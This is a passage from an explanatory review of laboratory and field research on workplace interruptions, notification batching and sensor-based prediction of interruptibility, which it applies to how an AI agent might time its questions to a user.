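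A window that appeared halfway through a half-minute task would have had to wait only about 15 seconds for the task to end. This strongly supports bounded deferral, at least when work divides into short, separate pieces. Someone writing a contract may not reach a comparable boundary for an hour. Even among people interrupted between tasks, a window was more annoying after a hard sum (10.3) than after an easy form (4.8), and one participant said they wanted more of a break after a harder task before the window appeared. A program might therefore be less annoying if it waited a little longer after a hard task ended.

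### Whether the message concerns the work

These interruptions were all unrelated to the task they interrupted. Czerwinski, Cutrell and Horvitz (2000) varied the relevance and timing of instant messages. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, cite them as finding that messages very closely matched to the task made the task easier.

According to Bailey and Konstan's summary, Czerwinski and colleagues sent messages to people who were planning a task, carrying it out or evaluating the result. People took longest to turn to a message while they were carrying out the task, but messages disrupted their work most while they were evaluating the result. In later experiments, the same three researchers found that messages disrupted searches and led people to ask more often to be reminded what they were searching for, as the memory-for-goals model would predict.

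Mark and colleagues tested the relevance of interruptions in a task closer to office work. Forty-eight people, most of them German university students, played a personnel manager clearing an inbox after a vacation. In each of three rounds, they used a sheet of facts about the company to answer 12 e-mails, with instructions to be quick, correct and polite. One round had no interruptions. In the other two, a "supervisor" interrupted them every two minutes by telephone or instant message, and they had to respond at once. The supervisor's questions were about personnel in one of these rounds, such as how many employees were in the department that day, and about something else in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a company party.

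| Average | No interruptions | Questions on the same subject | Questions on another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the e-mails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per e-mail | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (scale to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The subject of the questions made no reliable difference to the time people took or to their stress. Mark and colleagues note that workers in an earlier field study had described interruptions on the same subject as helpful, and conclude that people may see a benefit even when these interruptions are just as disruptive as others. The result is compatible with that of Czerwinski and colleagues, because a question about personnel shared a topic with the e-mails but did not help participants write their replies.

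Surprisingly, people worked faster when they were interrupted. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose, and that this raises their stress, frustration and effort.

Two details limit what this means for a working day. The times in the table leave out the time people spent answering the supervisor. They saved a little over two minutes on the e-mails but had about ten interruptions, one every two minutes. If each took more than 15 seconds, they finished later than they would have without interruptions. The finding that quality did not suffer rests on counts of mistakes such as typing errors and misspelled names and on a score for polite phrases, with no grading of whether the replies were correct or useful.

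### A contrary result

Conard and Marsh (2010), in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, found that interruptions made people much slower. They gave 110 American undergraduates a 100-piece jigsaw puzzle, told them to finish it quickly and showed them the stopwatch. One group did the puzzle without interruption and then did a word search. In a second group, the experimenter came in after about six minutes and moved the student to another table to do the word search for four minutes. In a third group, the experimenter did this four times for a minute each.

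The uninterrupted students finished the jigsaw in 20.1 minutes on average. Excluding time spent on the word search, those interrupted once took 25.3 minutes and those interrupted four times took 26.1. The paper's title continues "But Don't Affect Stress, Pressure or Flow", which seems to contradict Mark and colleagues on feelings as well as speed.

Conard and Marsh's findings on stress are closer to Mark's than they seem. On a five-point scale, students interrupted four times rated the session as significantly more stressful than uninterrupted students did (2.2 against 1.6). Conard and Marsh play this down because all the ratings were low. The interrupted groups also reported more time pressure (3.3 against 2.8), but that difference could be due to chance. Small changes in how a person felt were easier to detect in Mark's experiment because each participant rated all three conditions, while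 each of Conard and Marsh's students rated only one, with a single question for each feeling.

Mark's interrupted participants answered the supervisor's questions on top of the same number of e-mails, so some of their extra stress may have come from the extra work. Bailey and Konstan make this criticism of an earlier experiment by Zijlstra and colleagues (1999), in which interruptions also made people both faster and more anxious. In the jigsaw experiment, everyone did the word search, which may be another reason that stress differed less. But in Bailey and Konstan's own experiment, both groups did equal work and anxiety still rose twice as much with badly timed interruptions, which suggests that such interruptions cause some stress by themselves.

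The disagreement about speed is real, and several differences between the experiments could explain it.

The most likely explanation is that people in a hurry can write a shorter e-mail but still have to place all 100 pieces of a jigsaw. Mark's participants wrote 4 to 7 per cent fewer words when interrupted, which probably accounts for part of the 10 or 11 per cent they saved in time.

The tasks also differ in how much a person can lose to an interruption. An e-mail took about two minutes and a half-written reply stayed on the screen, so there was little to lose. Someone doing a jigsaw has to remember which pieces she has already tried and where she saw a particular piece. Conard and Marsh cite an experiment by Ratwani and Trafton (2006) in which people copying numbers were slow on the first step after an interruption but faster than uninterrupted people on the steps that followed. It may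 be easier to speed up this way in routine work than in a puzzle.

The jigsaw experiment also used a bigger interruption than a quick question answered at one's desk. The students went to another table to do another puzzle and were away from their work for four minutes in all.

The jigsaw result may also be partly due to chance. Each group had different students, and Conard and Marsh did not measure their speed beforehand. The uninterrupted group was the smallest, at about 25 students, and rated its own puzzle skill slightly higher than the others did, though not reliably so. The overall difference in times was only just statistically significant. It is also odd that one interruption added 5.2 minutes and four added only 6.0, since four should have added far more if each caused its own delay. Conard and Marsh suggest that the total time away matters more than the number of interruptions,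 but they could not test this because both interrupted groups were away for a total of four minutes.

*Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) offers some support for the idea that the type of task matters. Interruptions of between 30 seconds and two minutes harmed reading comprehension, visual search and the monitoring of a changing situation, but by different amounts. A direct test would interrupt the same people in the same way during a task they could shorten and one they could not, but no one has done this yet. Without that test, it is unsafe to tell a manager that interruptions make people faster or that they slow work by a quarter.

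### Putting a question to someone at work

Designers of an agent that asks questions must decide whether users can postpone a question, which questions are worth asking during other work, and when to ask them. The experiments give separate evidence on each decision. McFarlane varied how much control people had over interruptions, but all the interruptions were irrelevant to the game. Bailey and Konstan varied when the interrupting window appeared, but nobody could postpone it. Mark and colleagues varied the subject of the interruptions, but people had to answer immediately, and the supervisor called every two minutes regardless of what they were doing.

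Letting the user postpone the question is usually the safest choice. The agent booking the Lisbon trip could show a small marker that it has a question about flights, and the traveller could open it when she finishes her paragraph. But McFarlane found that people who could postpone interruptions left more of the interrupting tasks undone and took longer to get to them. An agent that can't continue without an answer therefore also needs a deadline. If the airline will hold the fare until noon, the agent can leave the marker up during the morning and open a window shortly before twelve. Three of McFarlane's players suggested a similar combination, in which the software picks the moment by default and the person can overrule it.

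The software's timing probably matters less when users can postpone an interruption, because they can choose the moment themselves. McFarlane's players said that switches came at more convenient points in the game under negotiated interruption than under immediate or scheduled interruption. Timing matters most for questions that need an answer soon, and delaying those by even a few seconds may be worthwhile.

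An agent should not assume that a question will cause little disruption merely because it concerns the project the person is working on. Suppose the traveller is writing the agenda for her Lisbon meetings. A question about which flight she prefers concerns the same trip, but Mark's evidence suggests it would disrupt her about as much as a question about hot dogs. A question that settles something she is about to write, such as whether the first meeting is on Tuesday or Wednesday, is closer to the messages that Czerwinski and colleagues found helpful.

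Asking at a bad moment can also make the answer worse. McFarlane's players made the most wrong matches when interruptions were immediate. Bailey and Konstan's participants answered the news and stock questions about 15 per cent faster when the questions interrupted a task, though the difference was only marginally reliable. The earlier value-of-information calculation for the non-refundable ticket assumed that the traveller always answers correctly. If one hurried answer in ten were wrong, the value of asking her would fall from 24 minutes to 18.

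The errors that Bailey and Konstan found on undisturbed tasks suggest that evaluating each question separately misses some of the harm. If people work less accurately because a question might come at any moment, an agent causes errors even during an hour in which it asks nothing. Making each question less disruptive would reduce these errors only indirectly. The agent would prevent them by promising not to ask anything for a set period, provided that the user believes the promise.

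## Field studies of interruptions at work and on phones

People at work decide for themselves what to do after an interruption, whereas in a laboratory the experimenter gives everyone the same task and decides what happens next. Someone at work may leave a report half-written for an hour because something more urgent has come up. Researchers have studied this by following office workers with a stopwatch, asking people to keep diaries and logging their computer use. Others have switched off people's alerts for a while, or delivered them in batches, to see what changes.

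### Following people through the day

Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, shadowed 24 managers, financial analysts and software developers at a company that provided computing and accounting services to bond managers. An observer spent about 26 hours over three days with each person and noted the time of every phone call, document, e-mail and conversation to the second.

A phone call and a spreadsheet can be part of the same job, so the researchers grouped activities into "working spheres", pieces of work with a common purpose, such as preparing a proposal or fixing a client's problem. People worked in about 12 of them a day and spent an average of 11 minutes in one before switching or being interrupted. Interruptions ended 57 per cent of these stretches. The researchers counted an interruption only if it took someone to a different working sphere, which excluded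 a colleague's question about the current job.

Stretches of work that ended in an interruption lasted 12 minutes 40 seconds, compared with 8 minutes 58 seconds for the others. Mark and colleagues find it ironic that people are more likely to be interrupted as they become more involved in their work. But a longer job also allows more time for an interruption, so if jobs vary enough in length, the same pattern would appear even if interruptions came at random.

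Fifteen of the 24 people sat in cubicles next to a teammate. They worked for longer at a stretch than the other nine (about 12 minutes against 10), but interruptions ended a larger share of their stretches (63 per cent against 49). Colleagues could hear through the cubicle wall when someone was busy, so they waited for a natural break before coming over. This resembled bounded deferral, but without a fixed time limit.

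People returned to 77 per cent of their interrupted work on the same day. On average, they returned after 25 minutes 26 seconds and worked in 2.26 other working spheres in between. Some had trouble remembering where they had left off. One worker said he forgot what he had been testing and might test it again. Others did something else until they remembered. New windows on the screen made remembering harder by covering the cues people would have used, as the memory experiments would predict.

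The study covered one company, and the observers were not allowed to record video. They had to judge on the spot whether someone had abandoned a task or finished it, so they probably counted some finished tasks as interrupted ones.

### Diaries and computer logs

For *A Diary Study of Task Switching and Interruptions*, Czerwinski, Horvitz and Wilhite (2004) asked 11 people, including a stockbroker, a professor and a boat salesman, to record every change of task in a spreadsheet for a week. In the ten diaries the researchers analysed, people reported about 50 changes of task in the week, and their tasks lasted 53 minutes on average.

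That is almost five times the 11 minutes that Mark's observers found, but much of the gap comes from what each study counted as a task. The stockbroker listed every client call separately, while others covered hours of work in a line or two. Diaries also miss task switches that people forget or don't bother to record, and keeping one is itself an interruption. Any figure for how often office workers switch tasks therefore depends heavily on how researchers define a task.

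Diaries can record how hard a switch felt, which an observer cannot see. People rated returning to an interrupted task as harder than switching to other tasks. But the tasks they returned to were also longer (two hours on average, compared with 45 minutes) and involved more documents, so they might have been harder to start even without an interruption.

Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. Their program recorded which window was in use, how much of each window was visible, and when e-mail and instant-message alerts arrived. The employees received about four e-mail alerts and three instant-message alerts an hour.

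Because a log doesn't record why someone switched programs, Iqbal and Horvitz assumed that an alert had caused any switch to the e-mail or messaging program within 15 seconds. Some of these switches must have been coincidences, but too few to explain the numbers they found. People in their later study opened their e-mail about 20 times an hour, and at that rate roughly one alert in 12 would be followed by a visit within 15 seconds by chance.

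| | E-mail alerts | Instant-message alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by a switch within 15 seconds | 41% | 71% |
| Average time before returning to any suspended program | 9 min 33 s | 8 min |
| Further time before resuming the earlier work, after an immediate switch | 16 min 33 s | 10 min 58 s |

People who had gone to look at one message often stayed to do other things. They opened and wrote e-mails at about seven times their earlier rate and moved between programs more often. In interviews, they said they believed they controlled when they switched, but they did not realize how long they stayed away.

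After 27 per cent of alerts, people took more than two hours to return to the window they had been using. The researchers could not tell from the log whether some of them had already finished with that window, so this figure may overstate the harm.

There was also some sign that people tidied up their work before switching away from it. When they answered an e-mail alert immediately, they completed 12.8 paragraphs a minute between the alert and the switch, compared with 0.78 a minute before the alert. But they took only about two seconds to switch, so the higher rate means they pressed the return key once in a little under half the switches.

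### Where the 23 minutes come from

Many articles about distraction claim that people need about 23 minutes to recover from an interruption. Business Insider's *Smartphone notifications are becoming dangerous* gives a figure of close to 25 minutes "to get back on track after a distraction".

The figure of 23 minutes 15 seconds comes from an interview Gloria Mark gave to Gallup, the polling company. She was describing observations of 36 people, apparently the original 24 and a dozen more. They resumed 82 per cent of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes 15 seconds and about two other tasks. She presented this as good news, calling the delay "not so long". The same figures appear in the slides for her talk *The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008). The 2005 paper gives 25 minutes 26 seconds because it covers only the first group.

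Both figures measure the time between leaving a task and returning to it. People who repeated the figures described them as the time a person needs to recover concentration, which nobody had measured.

People spent most of those 25 minutes on other work. They visited 2.26 other working spheres on average before they returned, and typically spent 11 minutes in one at a time. Multiplying the two gives 25 minutes, which leaves no time to attribute to mental recovery. This estimate is rough because the 11-minute average excludes breaks and other personal activities, which may have taken up some of the 25 minutes.

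The gaps also can't all be lost time, because the working day is too short. The counts in the 2005 paper imply that each person went back to about 14 interrupted pieces of work a day. At 25 minutes each, the gaps would add up to almost six hours. But these people were at work for only about eight and a half hours a day, and the observers saw them working for nearly six of those.

The figure also leaves out much of the time and effort it takes to resume a task. The observers stopped timing a gap when the person turned back to the task. If she then spent three minutes rereading a document to find her place, they would have recorded those minutes as work on the task.

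The average is also a poor guide to a typical interruption. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the mean, so a few very long gaps must have raised the average. If the gaps followed a lognormal distribution, as such times often do, half would have lasted less than about 11 minutes. However, the average leaves out the 23 per cent of interrupted work that people did not resume that day.

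Using elapsed time as the cost of an interruption would make a decision model withhold useful alerts. In the earlier example, an alert about a moved meeting saved its recipient a wasted 20-minute walk. A program that counted every interruption as a loss of 23 minutes would never send that alert, even if it were certain that she had not heard about the move.

The time away can still matter if the interrupted task is urgent, because a 25-minute gap delays the task by 25 minutes. That delay belongs in the model as a cost of delay, which depends on the deadline. When Gallup asked about lost productivity, Mark replied that there must be some loss but that nobody knew how much.

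A recent laboratory experiment found that a phone notification disrupts mental processing for about seven seconds, according to Fournier, one of its researchers, in PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*. This is compatible with the 23 minutes, because the experiment measured a brief slowing of thought and Mark's observers measured when people went back to a job. The time people need to find their place again in real office work is probably between the two, but neither study measured it.

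### Interruptions that people choose or welcome

Self-interruptions made up 52 per cent of interruptions in the 2005 study and 44 per cent in the larger group. In the diaries, people attributed 40 per cent of their task changes to their own initiative and another 19 per cent to moving on to the next item on a list.

In Mark's larger group, the most common cause of interruption was a person coming into the cubicle (26 per cent). E-mail alerts caused 14.5 per cent, about the same share as people leaving their own cubicles. All automatic signals, including e-mail alerts, reminders and the voicemail light, caused about 16 per cent, so software that timed every alert perfectly would have improved only about one interruption in six. These observations were made before most people carried phones that send alerts, so the share may well be larger now.

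Some people interrupt themselves because they need a break from a hard problem. An analyst told Mark's team that he kept thinking about a problem in the background while he did other work. Mark told Gallup that she once had three free hours for a research paper but spent them on small jobs that had been piling up and wrote nothing. She suspected that finishing something quickly was rewarding in itself.

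People also welcome some interruptions. One manager in the 2005 study called interruptions about his current work "interactions", because they helped him think, and used "disruptions" for those that took him to another subject. In Mark's later laboratory experiment, though, questions on the same subject were no less stressful than questions on a different one.

Alerts can be useful even when people don't act on them. Iqbal and Horvitz's participants said they kept alerts on to see what had arrived and decide whether to look. Someone expecting a message from a client, for example, can keep working when an alert shows that a message is from someone else. The earlier formula for an alert's value leaves out this benefit.

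### Why watching people cannot show cause

Interruptions at work do not fall on people and tasks at random, so a difference between interrupted and uninterrupted work may have another cause.

Iqbal and Horvitz found that people went back sooner to windows that were still mostly visible than to windows covered by other windows. The visible window may have reminded them of the task, which would fit the laboratory findings about cues. But people may also leave a window in view because they mean to return to it soon. Software should keep suspended work in sight if visibility acts as a reminder, but doing so would achieve little if visibility only reflects an intention to return.

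In the 2005 study, people returned to their work after about 23 minutes when someone else had interrupted them and after 29 minutes when they had interrupted themselves, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Mark and colleagues suggest that people may have been more absorbed in the work that others interrupted, and keener to get back to it. Those who interrupted themselves may have done so because they were stuck. The difference therefore doesn't show that interruptions by others do less harm.

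Gould, Cox and Brumby (2016) gave a fixed data-entry task to people who worked online from home, in offices or in cafés. These workers switched to something else about every five minutes, usually for around 30 seconds. Those who switched more often were considerably slower, even after the researchers subtracted the time spent away from the task. Everyone had the same task, so differences in the work cannot explain this, but differences between people could, since someone who is tired or bored may both work slowly and switch often.

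To separate these explanations, researchers have to change people's interruptions and measure the effects, ideally assigning people to treatments at random. Several have done this with alerts, which are much easier to control than interruptions from colleagues.

### A week without e-mail alerts

In *Notifications and Awareness*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) logged the computer use of 20 Microsoft managers and developers for two weeks. The participants turned off their e-mail alerts for the second week. Overall, they spent 30.5 per cent of their computer time in Outlook with alerts and 31.7 per cent without, and the share spent in their main work programs rose from 33.2 to 34.8 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

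In the first week, visits to Outlook lasted 75 seconds on average when they followed an alert and 134 seconds when people made them unprompted. Alerts led to absences of almost ten minutes in the 2007 logs, but those absences included time in all the other programs that people visited before they returned.

Twelve people opened Outlook 41 per cent less often on average in the second week, and the other eight opened it more often. Iqbal and Horvitz conclude that some people can concentrate better without alerts, while others check Outlook more to make up for the missing alerts.

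But the study had no control group that kept its alerts on, so it could not test whether the changes were larger than they would have been without the treatment. People's e-mail habits vary from week to week, and sorting people into those who went up and those who went down will show a rise in one group and a fall in the other even if the treatment did nothing. In the survey afterwards, seven people said they had checked more often and six said less, which is some evidence that the difference was real, though people are not always good judges of their own habits.

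Seventeen of the 18 people who answered the survey wanted their alerts back. One of them reported being more productive without alerts but liking to keep up with new mail. The researchers had recruited only people who already had alerts switched on, so the sample excluded anyone who had disliked them enough to turn them off.

### Silencing phones and batching their alerts

*Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (Pielot and Rello, 2017) asked 30 volunteers to go without phone notifications for a day. They felt less distracted and more productive, but they also worried about not replying as quickly as others expected. Two years later, half of them were still following the plans they had made, so the day may have had a lasting effect on at least some of them. *Silence Your Phones* (Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn, 2016) tested a longer period and found that people reported less inattention and restlessness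 with alerts off.

If silence makes people anxious and constant alerts distract them, delivering alerts in batches might avoid both problems. In 2019, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, tested this with 237 smartphone owners in India, whom they had recruited through an online job market. For one week, everyone received notifications as usual. For the next two weeks, an app delivered them on one of four schedules, which the researchers assigned at random:

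- as they arrived
- every hour
- three times a day, at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.
- never

Participants could still open any app to check for messages, so the experiment changed only how notifications reached them. Each evening they answered questions about their day.

People who received their notifications in three batches a day said they were more attentive, less stressed, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than people who received them on the usual schedule. People who received no notifications got few of these benefits and felt more anxious and more afraid of missing something.

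Fitz and colleagues contradict themselves in their abstract, reporting that people who got their notifications in three batches felt more productive and then that they reported lower productivity. The "lower" is probably a slip, because the researchers' later summary, *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, includes only the favourable result. Either way, the study recorded only people's opinions of their productivity and did not measure their work.

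Because the researchers assigned the schedules at random, these differences are better evidence of cause than the shadowing studies or the logs. But the researchers used 27 measures of mood, attention and phone habits, and with that many, a few will usually show a difference by chance. Participants also knew which schedule they were on, and those who had heard that notifications are harmful may have expected to feel better. The researchers excluded about 31 per cent of participants for answering too few of the surveys. People dropped out at similar rates with and without the new schedules, which makes it less likely that the exclusions distorted the comparison.

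A later trial casts doubt on how much notifications matter. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) reports a randomized experiment by University of Amsterdam researchers with 205 people, some of whom turned off their notifications for a week. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limits selective reporting, and measured phone use from logs. People without notifications checked their phones just as often and spent just as long on them. They felt no less distracted, no more productive and no more in control. They reported checking their phones less out of habit, but were more afraid of missing out.

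This agrees with the result in India, where people who received no notifications also gained little and worried more. It is harder to reconcile with Kushlev and colleagues' findings on inattention. The Amsterdam researchers did not test batches, so we can't tell from their results whether three deliveries a day would have helped. Batching may help when silencing notifications does not, because people who know that a delivery is coming at three o'clock have less reason to keep checking. To test this, researchers would have to log how often people on each schedule look at their phones between deliveries.

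Batching suits messages that can wait, such as a friend's photograph, better than questions that hold up work. On the schedule in Fitz's trial, an AI agent that needed an answer at 9.05 a.m. would sit idle until 3 p.m. unless it could work on something else or reach the person sooner. People in the trial could open an app whenever they thought something urgent might have come, but a person who doesn't know that an agent is stuck has no reason to look.

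## Estimating the cost of interrupting a particular person now

A batch of alerts scheduled for three o'clock arrives then even if the recipient is in the middle of a difficult paragraph. A program that chooses when to interrupt has to estimate what an interruption would cost this person now. The decision models took this cost as an input, such as $2.00 for someone who is writing. Researchers have tried to estimate it by asking people to rate their interruptibility (how willing or able they are to be interrupted), asking what they would pay to avoid an interruption, and inferring the cost from their behavior.

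### Ratings, prices and behavior

Ratings, such as answers to "How interruptible are you, from 1 to 5?", are the easiest to collect, but a 4 on that scale cannot be weighed against a message that loses 5 cents of value a minute. To get a measure that could be, Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid the disruptive part of an alert, a method decision analysts had long used in medicine. Nobody actually pays, so a careless answer has no consequences, and a rich person may name a higher price than a poor one for the same disturbance. Behavior can be observed without asking any questions, but it is harder to interpret, because someone who ignores an alert may be concentrating or may not care about the message.

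Horvitz and Apacible (2003) combined prices for interruptions with sensing. They recorded three office workers for a total of about 15 hours while software logged their computer activity. The workers then watched the recordings and marked how costly an interruption would have been at different points. Software used these ratings to build probabilistic models that estimated the cost from calendars, computer activity, sound and video. Calendars and signs of a conversation were useful predictors.

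Reviewing a recording doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but it takes hours, and people watching themselves sit still at a screen may not remember how hard they were thinking. The models had about five hours of recordings per person, so they could have learned only a few kinds of working day.

### A program that asks whether you are busy

*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) replaced the recordings with a small window that appeared from time to time while people worked. It played a short harp sound and offered two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy". If the person didn't click within a minute, the window disappeared, and the program recorded her as busy if she had been using the computer or talking.

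Each answer labelled the data the computer had sensed at that moment, including typing, the titles of open windows, how often the person had switched between them, her calendar, her location and whether anyone was speaking. The program learned to predict the label from these signals. The user then had to give only two prices, one for being interrupted when busy and one for when free. One participant set these at a dollar and nothing, so if the program estimated an 80 per cent chance that this person was busy, it put the cost of interrupting at 80 cents.

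The researchers tested the program on four colleagues over several weeks. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time for a program manager, 85 per cent for one developer, 71 per cent for another and 70 per cent for a development team leader. These figures are hard to judge because Horvitz and colleagues do not report how often each person was busy. If the team leader was busy 70 per cent of the time, a program that always predicted "busy" would have been right just as often.

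The test may also have been too easy, because the researchers tested the model on a random fifth of each person's answers. Someone who is busy at 10.15 is probably still busy at 10.30, so for many test answers the training data would have included a similar answer from around the same time. A program in daily use has to predict next week's answers from this week's.

### Spending attention to save it

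BusyBody learns when to leave people alone by interrupting them with questions. Its four users found this somewhat annoying but stayed friendly toward the program. Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, looked for a way to learn as much from fewer questions. They gave 37 Microsoft employees one of four versions for two weeks. The versions differed only in how they decided when to ask.

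| When the program asked | Questions a day | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random times | 21.4 | 65.8% | 7.4 |
| When it was unsure of the answer | 19.7 | 62.8% | 6.4 |
| When the answer was worth more than the interruption | 16.2 | 71.0% | 6.2 |
| The same, but it could also set aside old answers that no longer fitted | 4.7 | 69.8% | 4.9 |

The last two versions applied the value-of-information test to the program's own questions. The researchers assumed that a question cost $2 when the person was busy and $1 when she was free. They also assumed that wrongly treating her as free cost $2 and wrongly treating her as busy cost $1. The program asked only if it expected the value of better later predictions to exceed the cost of the question.

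The version that could set aside old answers asked roughly 36 questions in the first week and almost none in the second. The version that asked at random had asked roughly 256 by the end. If each question takes 20 seconds to answer, the selective version took 12 minutes of the user's time and the random one took 85. If each then saves the user two minutes a day, the selective version makes up that time in six working days and the random one in more than eight weeks.

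But probably neither program had learned enough to save anyone two minutes. People who got questions at random times answered "Busy" 73 per cent of the time. A program that always predicted "busy" would therefore have been right for about 73 per cent of that group's randomly timed test questions, while the model trained on their answers was right for 66 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the 66 per cent includes the first days, when the model had hardly any data. If the other groups were equally busy, none of the four versions did better than always predicting "busy". The experiment is good evidence that a program can ask far fewer questions without predicting any worse, but it provides little evidence that the predictions were good.

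The annoyance scores probably understate the benefit of asking less, because everyone also received about two test questions an hour and could not tell them from the others. Of the 36 people who completed a survey, 22 thought the training would be worth the effort if it produced a system that reduced interruptions, but 24 wanted the questions confined to a short training period. A program that stops asking after a few days will have trouble detecting later changes, such as its user starting a new job.

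### What a microphone can tell

Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues (2005) at Carnegie Mellon University studied how much a program could learn from simple sensors. For *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, they put cameras and microphones in the offices of four senior university administrators and collected 602 hours of recordings. About twice an hour, a computer asked each person to rate their interruptibility from 1 ("highly interruptible") to 5 ("highly non-interruptible"). About a third of the 672 responses were 5s, counting 54 occasions when the person was there but did not answer, usually because of a phone call or a guest.

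Before building sensors, the researchers had people watch the recordings and note what a sensor might have detected, such as a phone call, a seated guest or a hand on the mouse. They then tested which of these signals predicted a rating of 5. The 30 best single predictors all involved talking or the telephone. A sensor that detected only whether anyone in the room was talking would have been right 75.9 per cent of the time.

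To see how well people do at the same task, Fogarty and colleagues showed 40 observers 15- or 30-second clips from just before the ratings. The observers guessed the exact rating 30.7 per cent of the time, barely better than the 29.4 per cent they would have scored by always answering 5. When they only had to separate the 5s from the rest, they were right 76.9 per cent of the time. Confident observers were no more accurate than the others.

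They rated the person as more interruptible than he or she had reported in half of their estimates, and as less interruptible in fewer than a fifth. The researchers, who had told them to imagine walking in and deciding whether to interrupt, suggest that people who want to interrupt tend to see others as available. The author of an alert, or an AI agent that needs an answer to finish its task, may have the same bias.

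Since about 70 per cent of ratings were below 5, a program that always interrupts is right about 70 per cent of the time. A more informative figure is the share of that program's mistakes that each method avoids, calculated here from the reported accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy of always interrupting | Share of mistakes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 76.9% | 70.6% | 21% |
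| Talking alone | 75.9% | 68.0% | 25% |
| Talking, phone, keyboard, mouse and time of day | 79.2% | 68.0% | 35% |
| Best model from all the signals | 82.4% | 68.0% | 45% |

The comparison favours the models somewhat. They could draw on the five minutes before each rating, while observers saw at most 30 seconds and did not know the people they were judging. The researchers also searched almost 500 versions of the signals for the combination that predicted best, and with only four people, some of its accuracy may have been luck. A quicker method of choosing signals produced models only about as accurate as the observers.

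### Real sensors and different jobs

For *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, Fogarty, Hudson and Lai (2004) installed working sensors in the offices of ten people at a corporate research laboratory. They used a microphone, switches on the door and telephone, motion detectors, and a log of computer activity. Their model was right 79.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for a program that always interrupts.

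Despite its accuracy, the model recognized only 135 of the 292 moments (46 per cent) that people had rated 5, the worst rating for an interruption. A program that relied on it would have interrupted people at more than half of those moments. It would still have done better than a program that ignored timing, since about 20 per cent of the moments the model judged acceptable were rated 5, compared with 30 per cent of all moments.

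Separate models for each kind of job did better, and they relied on different signals:

- For two managers, the best sign was that the phone had been off the hook in the last 15 seconds. The model recognized 81 per cent of their worst moments.
- For five researchers who spent much of their time programming, it was talk during at least half of the previous minute, followed by mouse activity in a programming tool. The model recognized 61 per cent.
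- For three interns who shared offices, so that a voice in the room might have nothing to do with them, it was mouse activity in a programming tool. Motion detectors also helped, as they did for nobody else. The model recognized 37 per cent.

Heavy typing could be a sign that a person is interruptible, although many people would take it as a reason to stay away. The researchers were more interruptible when they had typed at least 60 characters in the last 15 seconds.

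### Reading the cost from a delayed response

A conversation is easy to detect, but a person silently working out a problem looks much like one who is daydreaming. Fogarty, Ko and colleagues (2005), in *Examining Task Engagement in Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, therefore studied programmers working alone in a laboratory. Each had 70 minutes to fix and extend a drawing program. About every three minutes, an icon flashed, and when the programmer clicked it, a two-digit multiplication problem filled the screen.

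Fogarty and colleagues measured the interruption lag, the time each programmer took to click, instead of asking for ratings. In recordings of ten programmers, they had noticed that people finished an edit, or finished moving to the line of code they were looking for, before they responded. Some delays of more than a minute, which looked like missed alerts, occurred because the programmer had just pasted in a large block of code and was making all the changes it needed. The researchers had also considered counting programming errors, but interruptions caused too few of them, probably because people could choose when to respond.

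They then tested a model on 20 more programmers. People responded almost at once in 278 of 475 cases, after 2.3 seconds on average. They took about 7 seconds in 143 cases and about 43 seconds in the other 54. The model used events in the programming tool to predict whether a person would respond at once. The most important predictor was whether the person had changed any text in the last 15 seconds. The model was right 71.8 per cent of the time, compared with 58.5 per cent for always guessing that the person would respond at once.

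The researchers could also adjust the model with almost no loss of accuracy. One setting recognized 75 per cent of the good moments and 68 per cent of the bad ones, while another recognized 90 per cent of the good ones and 46 per cent of the bad ones. The second setting suits alerts that lose value quickly, because it seldom holds one back unnecessarily.

An AI coding agent that works in its user's editor could easily collect these signals. But the interruption lag shows only that someone wanted to postpone an interruption, and a programmer who waits 43 seconds to finish her edit may lose very little. The measure predicts the harm from an interruption she could not have postponed, a kind that Fogarty and colleagues did not test.

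### Waiting for a breakpoint

Some systems don't estimate a cost and look only for breakpoints, the moments between two units of work. In the timing experiments described earlier, researchers had chosen these moments themselves. Iqbal and Bailey point out in *Oasis* that this left it unclear whether software could find them. Their system found breakpoints by applying statistical models to a user's activity. It did not need to know what the task was, according to Iqbal's dissertation, *A Framework for Intelligent Notification Management in Multitasking Domains*.

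*Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) tested whether the system worked on new tasks and whether people benefited. The system found breakpoints reasonably well but had trouble telling large ones from small ones. In a second study, people were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications arrived at breakpoints than when they arrived immediately. The best kind of breakpoint also depended on how relevant the message was, so a system that confuses large and small breakpoints may deliver a minor notice at the end of a paragraph when it should wait for the end of a chapter.

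Software can infer less about what a person is doing from a phone, since the user's main activity may be a conversation or a walk. *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity* proposes holding alerts until the end of a period of phone use, when attention is already shifting. That may be a bad time for someone who is putting the phone away because a friend has arrived.

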